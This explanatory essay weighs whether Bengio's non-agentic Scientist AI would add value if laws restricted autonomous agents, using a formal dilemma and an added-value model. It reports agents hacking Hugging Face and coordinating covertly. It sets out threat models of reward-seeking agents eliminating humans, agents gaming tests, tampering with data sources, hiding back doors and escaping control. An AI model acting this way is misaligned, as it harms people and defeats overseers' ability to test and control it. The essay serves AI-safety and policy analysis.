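# Would Scientist AI still be needed if governments could restrict autonomous AI agents?

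## What are Scientist AI and a restriction on autonomous agents?

Scientist AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that would build explanations of the world and give probabilities for answers to questions. It is meant to be non-agentic, which means it would have no goals of its own to pursue in the world. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, set out the idea with twelve co-authors in 2025 and develops it at LawZero, a non-profit he launched that year. He offers it as an alternative to autonomous agents, AI systems that plan and act in the world to reach goals with little human direction. The leading AI companies are working hard on agents, and Bengio thinks that sufficiently capable ones could permanently escape human control.

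Bengio also wants governments to restrict agents by law. One objection to proposing both is that Scientist AI seems unnecessary if governments can keep dangerous agents from existing, and if they cannot, it is hard to see whom Scientist AI would stop. The strength of this objection depends on what exactly Scientist AI would do and what kind of law governments would pass.

The question is pressing because OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days in the summer of 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by outside evaluators, describes how the agents coordinated the hack on a message board that nobody had sanctioned. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio warned that such behaviour could get worse as models become more capable, unless developers revisit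 the principles they use to train them.

### How the system would work

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide Scientist AI into a world model and an inference machine. The world model takes in observations and proposes theories that would explain them, each one a causal account in the form of logical statements. It keeps many theories in play at once and gives each a weight. The weight rises with how probable the observations would be if the theory were true, and it falls with the theory's length, halving for every extra bit that the theory takes to state. Ten needless bits therefore cut the weight by a factor of 1,024. For a theory T of length L(T) and data D:

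P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−L(T))

The inference machine takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and returns the probability of Y. Ideally it would get there by averaging over what every theory implies, each in proportion to its weight:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D), summed over all theories T

Suppose two theories explain a drug's trial results equally well and take equally long to state. One implies a 60% chance of liver damage at a higher dose, and the other implies 2%. The inference machine should report the average, 31%. Bengio and colleagues argue that ordinary training doesn't push a network to average theories this way, because a network that relies only on the second theory fits the data just as well. That network would report 2% with great confidence.

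Nobody can list all possible theories, so in practice a neural network has to approximate the average. Much of its training data can come from the world model, which can simulate as many cases as the available computing power allows. The authors compare this to Go, where the rules fit on a page of code but strong play takes a large network, which can learn from games generated using the rules. They expect more computing power to bring the answers closer to the correct probabilities, making the system safer and more accurate, whereas they expect it to make today's agents less safe.

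Human text is hard to learn from because people lie and make mistakes. Scientist AI therefore treats a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and treats the sentence's truth as a hidden cause that it has to infer. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's restatement of the design, gives the example of an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat. A model that imitates this text will repeat the claim, while a model that learns from statements with their sources attached will mostly learn about the people who make it.

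Other features exist purely for safety. The system keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot carry a plan over. Each question also has a single correct probability, so the system cannot choose among answers for their effect on the reader. Bengio and colleagues point out that this fails when the premises of a question contradict each other, because the conditional probability is then zero divided by zero and any number satisfies the training objective. They propose that the system reject such questions. A real network will also never reach the exact optimum, so the guarantee of a single answer holds only approximately.

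Scientist AI remains a research plan. Bengio and colleagues concede that researchers had tried its methods for weighing theories only in narrow domains, on theories short enough for networks much smaller than those of the leading AI models. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues still described the work as under way. In their revised design, an estimator supplies the probabilities and a separate generator proposes hypotheses and arguments. Only the estimator has to be neutral, because it checks whatever the generator produces. To keep it neutral, they would train it on hypothetical questions about what would happen if it gave one answer or another. They write that they have yet to solve the problem of ensuring that it answers those questions accurately.

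### What makes a system an agent

The argument that Scientist AI is safe depends on an account of agency with three parts, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions a system can take. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is a preference for one state of the world over another. A chess engine has this preference because it chooses moves in order to win. A classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, though it would acquire one if its makers gave one class double weight. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning.

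Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI could escape control only if it has intelligence, goals and the power to act. Someone with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant and full of wishes but still be unable to move. A system with great power to act but no goals has no reason to use that power in any particular way. Scientist AI is meant to keep the intelligence but limit both the goals and the power to act. Its only actions are to output probabilities, and its training never rewards it for what happens in the world afterwards. Removing one of the three would be enough in theory, but Bengio and colleagues want to limit two for redundancy, because agency comes in degrees.

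It is debatable how much this argument establishes, since it rests on definitions and its wording has softened. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues held that removing a single part is enough to eliminate agency, but in 2026 they held only that doing so substantially reduces the associated risks. The limit on affordances is also looser than it sounds, as they grant, because people act on the answers they get. A user can also build an agent from the system by repeatedly feeding its answers and fresh observations back into it.

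### Three intended uses

As a research tool, Scientist AI would maintain a range of theories about, say, a disease, and propose the experiments most likely to distinguish between them. Humans would run or simulate the experiments and give it the results. Its proponents argue that choosing an informative experiment doesn't require an agent that wants to make a discovery, because the choice is a calculation about uncertainty.

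As a guardrail, Scientist AI would estimate the harm an agent's proposed action could do and block the action if the risk is too high.

Scientist AI would help researchers find out whether, and how, anyone can build a superintelligent agent with real assurance that it is safe. Superintelligence here means AI that exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual work. Bengio and colleagues do not want to ask an agent they have no grounds to trust, because it might supply code with back doors that humans would miss. The main reason they give for wanting a safe superintelligence is to defend against a rogue one.

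These uses matter in different circumstances. The research tool is worth having whether or not anybody builds agents. A guardrail is useful only if there are agents, and help with safe superintelligence matters mainly to a society that may one day build it. The short-term plan is to adapt existing language models into guardrails, while the full system, which developers would train from scratch, comes later. So the guardrail, which could be ready first, would have no use in a world without agents.

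### What "restricting agents" could mean

A restriction is any binding limit on building or running autonomous agents. Lawmakers could write one in several ways, some of which would also apply to Scientist AI.

The bluntest restriction is a ban on a type of system. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a call to ban the development of superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. It would apply to any system with that level of capability, whether or not the system is an agent, so it would also cover a Scientist AI with superhuman intelligence.

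Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed a different restriction in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 article in Science. They would stop developers from building dangerously capable "long-term planning agents". They define such an agent as an algorithm that produces plans and prefers one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon.

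Cohen, the lead author, explained the reasoning on the Center for AI Policy Podcast in September 2024. An advanced agent that learns from reward is likely to be very good at getting reward. To be sure of getting it indefinitely, the agent would have to eliminate anything that might interrupt the supply, including people. Testing cannot settle whether a particular agent would do this. An agent that can recognise a test will behave well until the test is over, and testers cannot safely give it a real chance to escape because it might succeed. Cohen concludes that nobody should build systems that are able to escape human control if no valid test can show that they are safe.

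A legislature would write the definition into law, choose a measurable proxy for capability, and ban every covered system above a set level. Cohen accepts that this would also ban some harmless systems. He suggests treaties or hardware controls to deal with other countries. He would relax the rule once scientists can show which agents are safe, and he would exempt systems that purely imitate humans. Scientist AI would seem to fall outside the definition however capable it became, because it doesn't rank plans by how well they achieve a goal. This is not entirely a coincidence, since Cohen and Bengio co-wrote both proposals.

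In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, of 23 September 2026, Bengio asked states to license frontier AI, the most advanced systems of the day, as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. This would put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. They would also have to carry liability insurance and report security incidents. Bengio co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The Canadian Press reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) that twenty countries jointly called for stronger oversight that same week, while the United States rejected any push to regulate.

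Bengio's licence would cover all frontier systems, so a powerful Scientist AI would need one too, though it would presumably get one more easily than an autonomous agent would. If Cohen is right that no valid test exists for a highly capable planning agent, a strict licensing requirement would amount to a ban on such agents until the science improves.

A regulator still needs something to measure, usually computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That is slightly less than developers were using in August 2025 for models near the state of the art; DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times the proposed limit. Oversight would begin at 10²² operations, which 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform in about a week. Of the eight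 proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of ways to verify and enforce AI treaties, only four name a threshold, and their thresholds for outright prohibition differ by up to a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

A cap of this kind would apply regardless of a system's purpose. Unless the law made an exception, it would stop a large Scientist AI as well as a large agent, even though Scientist AI is supposed to become safer with more computing power.

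The last option limits what agents may do once they are in use, without restricting training. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), a position paper, argues for rules based on how autonomously an agent operates. One argument for this approach is that some future agents may keep learning after release, which blurs the boundary between training and use that a cap on training relies on. Hadfield (2026), a co-author of the Science article, proposes an even lighter measure, a legal regime for registering and identifying autonomous agents. Registration by itself prevents little, but it would let a government know which agents are running and who is responsible for them.

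Bengio has consistently argued for both restriction and the alternative. He backed the Science proposal in 2024, and in 2025, the year he launched LawZero, he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, as BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reported. In one speech to the Security Council, he asked for licences and for technical work on AI that is "safe by design, guaranteed by international agreements". The 2025 paper gives reasons for wanting both. People could misuse Scientist AI or turn it into an agent, and Bengio and colleagues think that technical measures can't prevent this without legislation and treaties. They also expect treaties to reduce the risk of a rogue superintelligence but not remove it, so they want safe technology ready in case one is built anyway.

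## What does the dilemma say, and what does it assume?

In its short form, the dilemma is that Scientist AI is unnecessary if governments can restrict dangerous agents and useless if they cannot.

The word "can" causes trouble here, because a government may be able to restrict agents and still choose not to. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Bengio described governments as unwilling to regulate because they expect safety rules to hand an advantage to rival countries. Dangerous agents would then exist even though governments could have stopped them, so the first half of the short form would be false. The argument is stronger if it concerns whether a restriction actually holds, whatever the reason:

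1. Either a restriction on dangerous autonomous agents holds, or it fails.
2. If it holds, there are no dangerous agents, and the outcome is just as good without Scientist AI as with it.
3. If it fails, somebody builds dangerous agents, and the outcome is just as bad with Scientist AI as without it.
4. Whether the restriction holds does not depend on whether anybody builds Scientist AI.
5. Therefore Scientist AI has no added value.

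Added value is how much better the outcome is with Scientist AI than without it, including its indirect effects. For example, if the existence of Scientist AI changed what legislators did, the effects of that change would count towards its added value.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise. If the restriction would hold without Scientist AI, it would also hold with Scientist AI (premise 4), and the two worlds would turn out equally well (premise 2). If it would fail without Scientist AI, it would also fail with Scientist AI, and the two worlds would turn out equally badly (premise 3). Premise 1 rules out any other case.

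The short form is invalid because it leaves out premise 4. Even if Scientist AI would be worthless with or without a ban, it could still be valuable because it made a ban more likely. A student would make the same mistake by reasoning that there is no point in revising, because people who are going to pass don't need to and people who are going to fail won't benefit. Even if both claims were true, revising could still turn a fail into a pass.

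A critic only has to show that the added value is smaller than the cost, not that it is zero. LawZero has raised about $35 million and would need billions for a model on the scale of the leading companies' models, according to 80,000 Hours' summary of the interview, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026). But even this weaker claim is hard to defend in money terms if the stakes are anywhere near as large as Bengio thinks. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would have a present value of about $10 quadrillion. With that much at stake, a $10 billion project would pay for itself by improving the expected outcome by one part in a million. The critic would have a stronger case by pointing to things that money can't quickly buy, such as experienced researchers and the attention of politicians.

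### Where the argument comes from

Nobody seems to have published both halves of the dilemma together with the premises they need, so the numbered version is a reconstruction. Its individual parts have been published, and Bengio himself wrote some of the clearest statements of them.

The idea of keeping powerful AI as a mere tool is older than Scientist AI. *Tool AI*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, credits the term to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In a criticism of the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky agreed with the organisation that general AI would be dangerous if people built it as an agent, but he thought they didn't need to build it that way. His example was Google Maps, which shows the driver a route but doesn't drive the car. An obvious reply is that a self-driving car offers benefits that a map doesn't, so at least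 one company will want to build it and its competitors will feel they have to follow. That is most of the second half of the dilemma, because a safe tool doesn't remove anyone's reasons for building an agent.

Bengio granted much of this in *AI Scientists*, a blog post from May 2023. He argued that an AI that only produced theories could bring great benefits without anyone having to solve the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. This suggested banning powerful "executive" AIs, which act in the world, unless developers proved them safe. But he conceded that a ban would leave the political problem of getting people, companies and countries to comply. Guidelines would not stop somebody who expected a military or commercial advantage, or who wanted AI to replace humanity. Stopping them would probably take more international coordination than the world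 is used to, and Bengio wondered whether the current world order was suited to it.

In the original post, this concession came directly after the proposal for a ban. Bengio later inserted a sentence between them proposing another option, to use the AI Scientist as a guardrail that predicts the harm other systems' actions could do. Scientist AI would then be useful in a world that contains dangerous agents. The political problem remains, as Bengio acknowledges in the revised text, because people would still have to agree to use the guardrail.

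He came close to stating the other half of the dilemma a year later, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). If humanity solved the coordination problem perfectly, he wrote, solving alignment and control "would not be an absolute necessity", because everyone could refrain from experiments that might produce an uncontrolled AI. That is weaker than premise 2, because something unnecessary for survival can still be very valuable, and Bengio expects that humanity could benefit immensely if it solved both problems. He also doesn't think perfect coordination is achievable, given how many people, companies and countries are pursuing their own aims.

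Critics of Scientist AI have mostly attacked it on other grounds. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that the system would be unsafe, because its answer to a question about curing cancer might include instructions for building an agent, and that it would be a poor scientist, because an AI has to act in the world to learn what causes what. If these criticisms are right, Scientist AI has little value whether or not governments can restrict agents. The post also claims that a team that handicaps its AI in this way will always be behind teams that don't. This claim does bear on the dilemma, because a guardrail much less capable than the agent it checks may be easy to fool, which would support premise 3.

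Forum users have also objected that Scientist AI would do little about someone who releases a dangerous agent, and that keeping AI only a tool would fail for the same political reasons as a ban on building AI at all. The second objection is weaker against Bengio, who wants the law to enforce the choice, than against anyone who thinks a ban is hopeless but expects the world to settle for tools voluntarily.

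Strategists have long argued about a similar dilemma. In *House of cards* (1992), Colin Gray claimed that arms control has never worked and never can, because the countries most motivated to fight each other are the least interested in limiting their weapons. Sibylle Bauer, writing on conventional arms control after the Cold War, summarises the paradox as arms control being impossible when needed and unnecessary when possible. Bauer replies that it arguably remains useful, partly because its role has expanded and includes transparency, information exchange and verification as well as limits on weapons.

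The parallel with Gray's paradox is imperfect. In the paradox, rivalry between states explains both why arms control is needed and why it fails. Applied to AI, this would be an argument against the restriction. Under the dilemma, a restriction might hold, and the objection is only to Scientist AI, which Bengio wants alongside it. Bauer's reply still applies, since a policy that looks pointless when judged by one purpose may serve several.

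### Five assumptions

The premises are plausible only if one assumes the following:

1. Scientist AI's only value lies in stopping dangerous agents.
2. Scientist AI does nothing where restrictions fail.
3. Scientist AI does not change whether restrictions succeed.
4. Restrictions either work or fail.
5. Restrictions that work last for good.

Premise 2 assumes that Scientist AI is useful only for stopping dangerous agents. Bengio and colleagues reject this, since they also want to use it for research on problems such as those in the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. A defender of the dilemma could reply that other permitted systems would do the same work. Bengio and colleagues themselves observe that most research stays within one field, where specialised AI, such as systems that predict protein structures, may be enough for now. The relevant benefit is therefore what Scientist AI would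 add to the other AI that remained legal.

For premise 3 to be true, Scientist AI would have to be useless both when builders break a restriction and when no legislature passes one. The first is easier to believe, because people who are secretly breaking the law to build an agent are unlikely to install a guardrail that blocks its actions. In the second case, the builders are ordinary companies with customers and reputations to protect, and some of them might want a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues had this case in mind when they proposed guardrails for a society that goes ahead with agents despite the risks.

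According to 80,000 Hours, the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI used to be that the world wants agents and Scientist AI isn't one. Bengio now hopes to build a safe agent on top of the predictor, using it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. If this works, a company could have the agent it wants without the danger, and might choose it even if no law required it. That would be a strong answer to the second half of the dilemma, but the answer would come from a new kind of agent, with the non-agentic system only a step towards it.

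Scientist AI could affect whether governments adopt a restriction and how well they can enforce it. Bengio and colleagues hope that countries will find it easier to agree on rules if they can get many of AI's benefits safely. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a demonstrably safe way to build competent AI would make regulation much easier, although governments would still need regulation to deal with bad actors. Scientist AI could also make a restriction harder to enforce, for example if evaders turned a legal Scientist AI into an agent. Both effects could occur at once, and the dilemma depends on the net change.

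The fourth assumption is that every restriction either succeeds or fails, even a law that stops nine laboratories out of ten. One could save premise 1 by saying that a restriction holds only if there is no dangerous agent anywhere. "Failure" would then cover everything from one hidden project to an open race among all the leading companies, and premise 3 would have to be true in every such case. Bengio has argued against such all-or-nothing thinking about regulation. He writes that merely reducing the probability of catastrophe "would be a win", and he wants many layers of imperfect protection.

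Finally, the premises assume that a restriction either holds or fails once and for all. Several of the proposed restrictions, including the Future of Life Institute's ban on superintelligence, provide for their own end. A restriction might also end without anyone deciding to end it. Bengio notes that controls built into advanced chips could fail if researchers found a way to train AI with many orders of magnitude less computation. If a working restriction failed this way, it might matter a good deal whether the country had used the time it was in force to develop Scientist AI, but neither premise 2 nor premise 3 covers this case.

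Showing that one of these assumptions is false would defeat the argument, because a premise would lose its support. But it would not show that Scientist AI is worth building, since its added value could still be tiny or even negative.

### A formula for added value

A simple model can show how much depends on each of the first three assumptions. It keeps the other two, so the restriction either holds permanently or fails permanently. In the model, the enforcement level is the chance that the restriction holds, which is e0 without Scientist AI and e1 with it. Without Scientist AI, the outcome has value G if the restriction holds and B if it fails. Scientist AI adds b to G and d to B.

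The expected value of the outcome without Scientist AI is

e0·G + (1−e0)·B

and with Scientist AI it is

e1·(G+b) + (1−e1)·(B+d).

Subtracting the first from the second and rearranging gives

Added value = e0·b + (1−e0)·d + (e1−e0)·(G+b−B−d).

The term e0·b is the benefit under a working restriction, weighted by the original chance of having one. The term (1−e0)·d is the benefit where restrictions fail, weighted by the original chance of failure. The last term is the effect of Scientist AI on the chance of a working restriction. Each percentage point by which it raises or lowers that chance is worth one per cent of the gap between the world where restrictions work and the world where they fail.

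The dilemma amounts to the claim that b = 0, d = 0 and e1 = e0, which would make every term zero. None of these quantities has to be positive. The value of b would be negative if a small group used Scientist AI to seize power in a world without dangerous agents. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks extreme concentration of power is probably more likely than loss of control to AI. The value of d would be negative if Scientist AI mainly gave reckless developers a better starting point for an agent.

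This example uses G = 100 and B = 0, which only sets the scale, and a 20% chance that restrictions hold without Scientist AI. In it, Scientist AI adds 5 if restrictions hold and nothing otherwise. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. The table varies the assumptions one or two at a time.

| Case | b | d | e1 | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the dilemma's assumptions are true | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
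| Useful under a restriction, no effect on its chances | 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Useful under a restriction and makes it likelier to hold | 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| Useful under a restriction but makes it likelier to fail | 5 | 0 | 0.18 | −1.1 |
| Equally useful either way, no effect on the restriction's chances | 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 5 |

In the third case, the direct benefit under a restriction adds 0.20 × 5 = 1. The rise of five percentage points adds 0.05 × 105 = 5.25, more than five times as much. In the fourth case, the direct benefit is still 1, but a fall of two percentage points subtracts 0.02 × 105 = 2.1, so building Scientist AI makes things worse overall.

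With these numbers, the loss from weaker enforcement cancels the direct benefit when e falls by 1/105, or about 0.95 percentage points. A system that would be quite useful under a ban would therefore do net harm if it cut the ban's chance of holding from 20% to 19%. This is because a change in e is multiplied by nearly the whole gap between a world that keeps dangerous agents out and one that doesn't. If that gap is as large as Bengio believes, the effect of Scientist AI on politics and enforcement, whether good or bad, could easily outweigh its direct benefits to science.

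The break-even point is sensitive to the other inputs. If restrictions had an initial 80% chance of holding, the direct benefit would be much more likely to occur, and Scientist AI could lower that chance by about 3.8 percentage points before it did net harm. Setting d to 5 while leaving e0 at 20% raises the tolerable fall to 5 points. Restrictions are then four times as likely to fail as to hold, so a benefit that occurs if they fail counts four times as much as an equal benefit that occurs if they hold. Someone who is pessimistic about restrictions should therefore care more about d than about b.

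### Why uncertainty is not an answer by itself

One reply to the dilemma is that nobody knows whether restrictions will hold, so it is wise to prepare for both possibilities. Bengio often argues this way. He told 80,000 Hours that people should hedge their bets among approaches to safety, and that he finds even a 1% chance of everyone dying unacceptable.

This reply is incomplete, because a hedge has to be useful in at least one of the situations it covers. If b and d are both zero and Scientist AI leaves the enforcement level unchanged, its added value is zero whatever the chance that restrictions hold (e0), because an average of two zeros is zero. Fire insurance makes sense for people who don't know whether their house will burn down, but only because the insurer pays if it does.

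Even extreme caution doesn't make the reply work if d is zero. Someone who cared only about the worst case would compare B, the outcome of a failed restriction without Scientist AI, with B + d, the outcome of a failed restriction with it, and the two would be equal.

Uncertainty matters if one of the first three assumptions is false. Suppose d is 10, b is zero, and Scientist AI doesn't affect enforcement. Someone who is 90% sure that restrictions will hold should put Scientist AI's added value at 1, and someone who gives them a 20% chance should put it at 8. In this case Scientist AI is a hedge against restrictions failing, so it is worth more to people who think failure is more likely.

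Uncertainty about what Scientist AI would do in a given world can be enough to escape the dilemma's conclusion, while uncertainty about which world will come about is not. Suppose a policymaker thinks restrictions have a 20% chance of holding, and that if they fail, a guardrail is equally likely to be useless or worth 10. The expected value of d is then 5, and the 80% chance that restrictions fail is alone enough to give Scientist AI an added value of 4. This holds only if the possible harms don't cancel the possible benefits. If the guardrail were as likely to make matters worse by 10 as to improve them by 10, perhaps because companies trusted it and deployed agents they would otherwise have held back, the expected value of d would be zero.

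## What would Scientist AI provide while agents are restricted?

If a restriction prevented dangerous agents from being built, we would also lose any good they could have done, including scientific advances such as new drugs and materials. If Scientist AI could supply some of those advances and no other legal AI could, a world with a working restriction would be better off with Scientist AI, and that half of the dilemma would be wrong. Whether this is so depends on how much science an AI can do without acting, and on how much other legal AI would do anyway.

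### Research without an agent

Bengio and colleagues describe research as a cycle. Suppose doctors are studying an unexplained illness. They give Scientist AI their observations, such as symptoms and laboratory results, and its world model generates theories that would explain them. It might assign a 50% probability to a virus and 50% to a fault in the immune system. The system then looks for an experiment whose result would best distinguish the two theories. The doctors run or simulate that experiment and add the result to the data. The system recalculates the probabilities, and the cycle repeats.

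An experiment is more informative the more it can be expected to reduce uncertainty, which information theory measures in bits. If one theory has probability p and the other 1 − p, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when the theories are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. The information gain of an experiment is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty that will remain after it:

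Gain = H(before) − Σ P(result) × H(after that result), summed over all possible results

Suppose a tissue test has a 90% chance of a positive result if the cause is a virus and a 10% chance if it is the immune system. A positive result would raise the probability of a virus from 50% to 90%, and a negative one would lower it to 10%. Either result would reduce the uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, a gain of about 0.53. A blood test with chances of 60% and 40% would leave 0.97 bits, a gain of only 0.03. The doctors would have to repeat the blood test at least 19 times, with independent errors, to expect to learn as much as from one tissue test. They would learn nothing from a test that came out positive 90% of the time under both theories.

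The best experiment can change after each result. Once the tissue test is positive, repeating it would give only about 0.21 bits of information, and another test may be better.

Real research has too many possible experiments to score one by one. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to train a network, the experiment generator, to propose more informative experiments more often. A second network would estimate the information gain, or how much each kind of experiment tends to reveal. It could learn this from many simulated cases. For each case, the developers would sample an experiment, then a theory in proportion to its probability, then a result that would be likely if the theory were true. Laboratory work would start only after people picked a proposal.

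The generator looks a little like an agent, since its training rewards it for finding informative experiments. Bengio and colleagues warn that such a system might propose tampering with the source of its data. They would exclude such tampering from the experiments it can propose and have it treat its own computations as outside the hypothetical world. Another copy of Scientist AI would check whether the proposals are dangerous or unethical.

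These precautions seem reasonable while people decide what to run and the generator's rewards come only from simulations. They would be much less reassuring if a laboratory sent the proposals straight to robots and fed the results back automatically, because the whole loop would then plan and act by itself. The people in the cycle therefore help make it safe, even if they also slow it down.

An experiment's value also depends on more than information gain. *Towards World Models in Biomedical Research* (2026) proposes ranking experiments by expected information gain together with predicted usefulness, feasibility, cost and safety. If the tissue test cost thirty times as much as the blood test, the blood test would at first give more information for the money. A calculation that considers only the next experiment can also undervalue preparatory work. Building a better microscope would give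 the doctors no information about the illness, so it would score zero, even though it might make the decisive experiment possible. Scientists could plan such work themselves. Developers could instead extend the calculation to sequences of experiments, but that would bring the system closer to long-term planning.

### What prediction has already achieved

Nobody has built a full Scientist AI, so the evidence has to come from other systems. The clearest example is hurricane forecasting. *Operational Tropical Cyclone Forecasting with AI* (2026), a paper in Nature, introduced a model that Google DeepMind trained on global weather data and records of past storms. The model generates many possible futures up to 15 days ahead. According to the abstract, quoted in Human Progress' *AI Extends Lead Time for Global Tropical Cyclone Forecasts*, its forecasts of track, strength and size for storms from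 2023 to 2025 were on average at least a day ahead of those from the leading operational models, so its three-day forecasts were about as good as their two-day forecasts. Google's *Our WeatherNext 2 AI model demonstrated a massive leap forward* (2026) equates this gain to roughly a decade of meteorological progress.

The model has kept its advantage in real use. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported that by early September the model had predicted storm tracks better than every other publicly available model in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific. Its track forecasts were also more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's official ones.

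This model is non-agentic in every sense that matters here. It takes in the state of the atmosphere and produces forecasts, and people decide whom to warn and when to evacuate. It also learned entirely from records, since nobody can run experiments on hurricanes. It is good evidence that prediction can be very valuable without agency. But it covers only the weather and doesn't propose theories about storms, so it is weak evidence that a general theory-building system would work.

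The cyclone forecasting model also supports the dilemma. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced the model's open-source release, and a law against autonomous agents would not restrict it. The lives it saves are a benefit of non-agentic AI, but they can't be credited to Scientist AI.

The most impressive results in general science come from systems that are harder to classify. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in a day or less, while specialists in neighbouring areas would need much longer. Each problem has a definite answer that is hard to guess, and most require adapting a known method to a new case. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 with web access, for a total of $116. Several of its answers looked wrong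 at first, but the experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions.

Astra did this as an agent inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, where it could search the literature, write and run scripts, and act on the output. Without web access it still solved 46 problems, and the difference could be chance because each system attempted the set only once. Chandra and colleagues infer that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. But the models could execute code even when offline, so the experiment didn't test how well they would do by answering directly, which is the comparison a supporter of Scientist AI would most like to see.

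The agency in these tests was limited, since a person had chosen the question and the task ended with a number. A legislator might be willing to let an AI calculate inside a sealed computer for a few hours. But the same model can pursue quite different tasks elsewhere, so a restriction based on a model's general capability would probably still apply to it.

### Credit only for the difference

What Scientist AI would add depends on which other AI would stay legal. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) sorts the AI that scientists use into four kinds. The last column of the table is a judgement about how a ban on capable autonomous agents would probably affect each kind.

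| Kind of system | Example | Under a ban on capable agents |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised tool | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Legal |
| Assistant that responds to a researcher's requests | NotebookLM, which people use to review literature | Probably legal |
| Agent that breaks a research goal into tasks and pursues them | Google's Co-Scientist | Illegal above some level of capability |
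| AI that directs robots in a laboratory | "Self-driving" laboratories | Illegal above some level of capability |

Jedlička treats assistants and agents as points on a continuum, and notes that some products sold as assistants, such as ChatGPT Deep Research, already behave partly like agents. The more of these products a law allowed, the less Scientist AI would add.

Suppose, for illustration, that unrestricted agents would bring 100 units of scientific benefit over a decade, and that legal tools and assistants would bring 70 under a ban. If Scientist AI raised the total to 80, it would add 10 units, a third of the 30 lost to the ban. The added-value formula should use these 10 units as the benefit under a working restriction, rather than the 80 that would come from comparing Scientist AI with having no AI at all.

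Narrow tools could easily provide most of the benefit while agents are restricted. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a general Scientist AI could still help by producing training data for narrow systems, which would inherit some of its ability to generalise but know only about their own field. That would be a real contribution if the general system outperforms existing methods of building such tools.

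A stronger reason to expect a difference is that researchers often can't tell when to trust an AI's answer. Astra, working offline, wrongly rejected two of the physics problems as impossible. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, reached a false conclusion about how fast a series converges. Chandra and colleagues could catch these mistakes because they had reference solutions, but a scientist working on a new problem has none. A system that gave reliable probabilities for its answers would be useful even to people who already had a cleverer assistant.

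Scientist AI is meant to give reliable probabilities, but nobody has yet shown that its methods give more reliable ones than ordinary models do at the same scale. Developers of ordinary assistants also have good reason to improve reliability. Scientist AI could therefore plausibly add value by being more trustworthy, but how much is unknown.

The law could increase Scientist AI's advantage over ordinary assistants. If legislators froze the capability of ordinary assistants, because more powerful ones would be too easy to turn into agents, but exempted Scientist AI, the gap would widen every year that Scientist AI improved. A cap on computing power with no exemption would stall Scientist AI too, and its advantage might be close to zero. People may therefore disagree about whether Scientist AI is redundant because they are imagining different laws.

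### The argument that science needs agents

If agents are much better at science than other systems, Scientist AI would recover only a small part of what a ban gives up. The classic argument for agents' advantage is in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. Half of the essay makes the economic argument that people want results more than advice, and that a human who has to approve every step slows the system down. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects the market to choose tool AIs, but it matters less where a restriction holds, because nobody can legally buy the agent.

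The other half concerns intelligence, and would be true even under a perfect ban. Gwern argues that an AI learns better if it can choose what to compute, which data to study and which experiment to try. For example, suppose a physicist wants to find the temperature at which a material changes state, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing temperatures at random would take something like a thousand measurements. Repeatedly testing the midpoint and discarding the half that can't contain the answer would take ten. Gwern adds that an agent can always do what a tool does by declining to act, so with enough data the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

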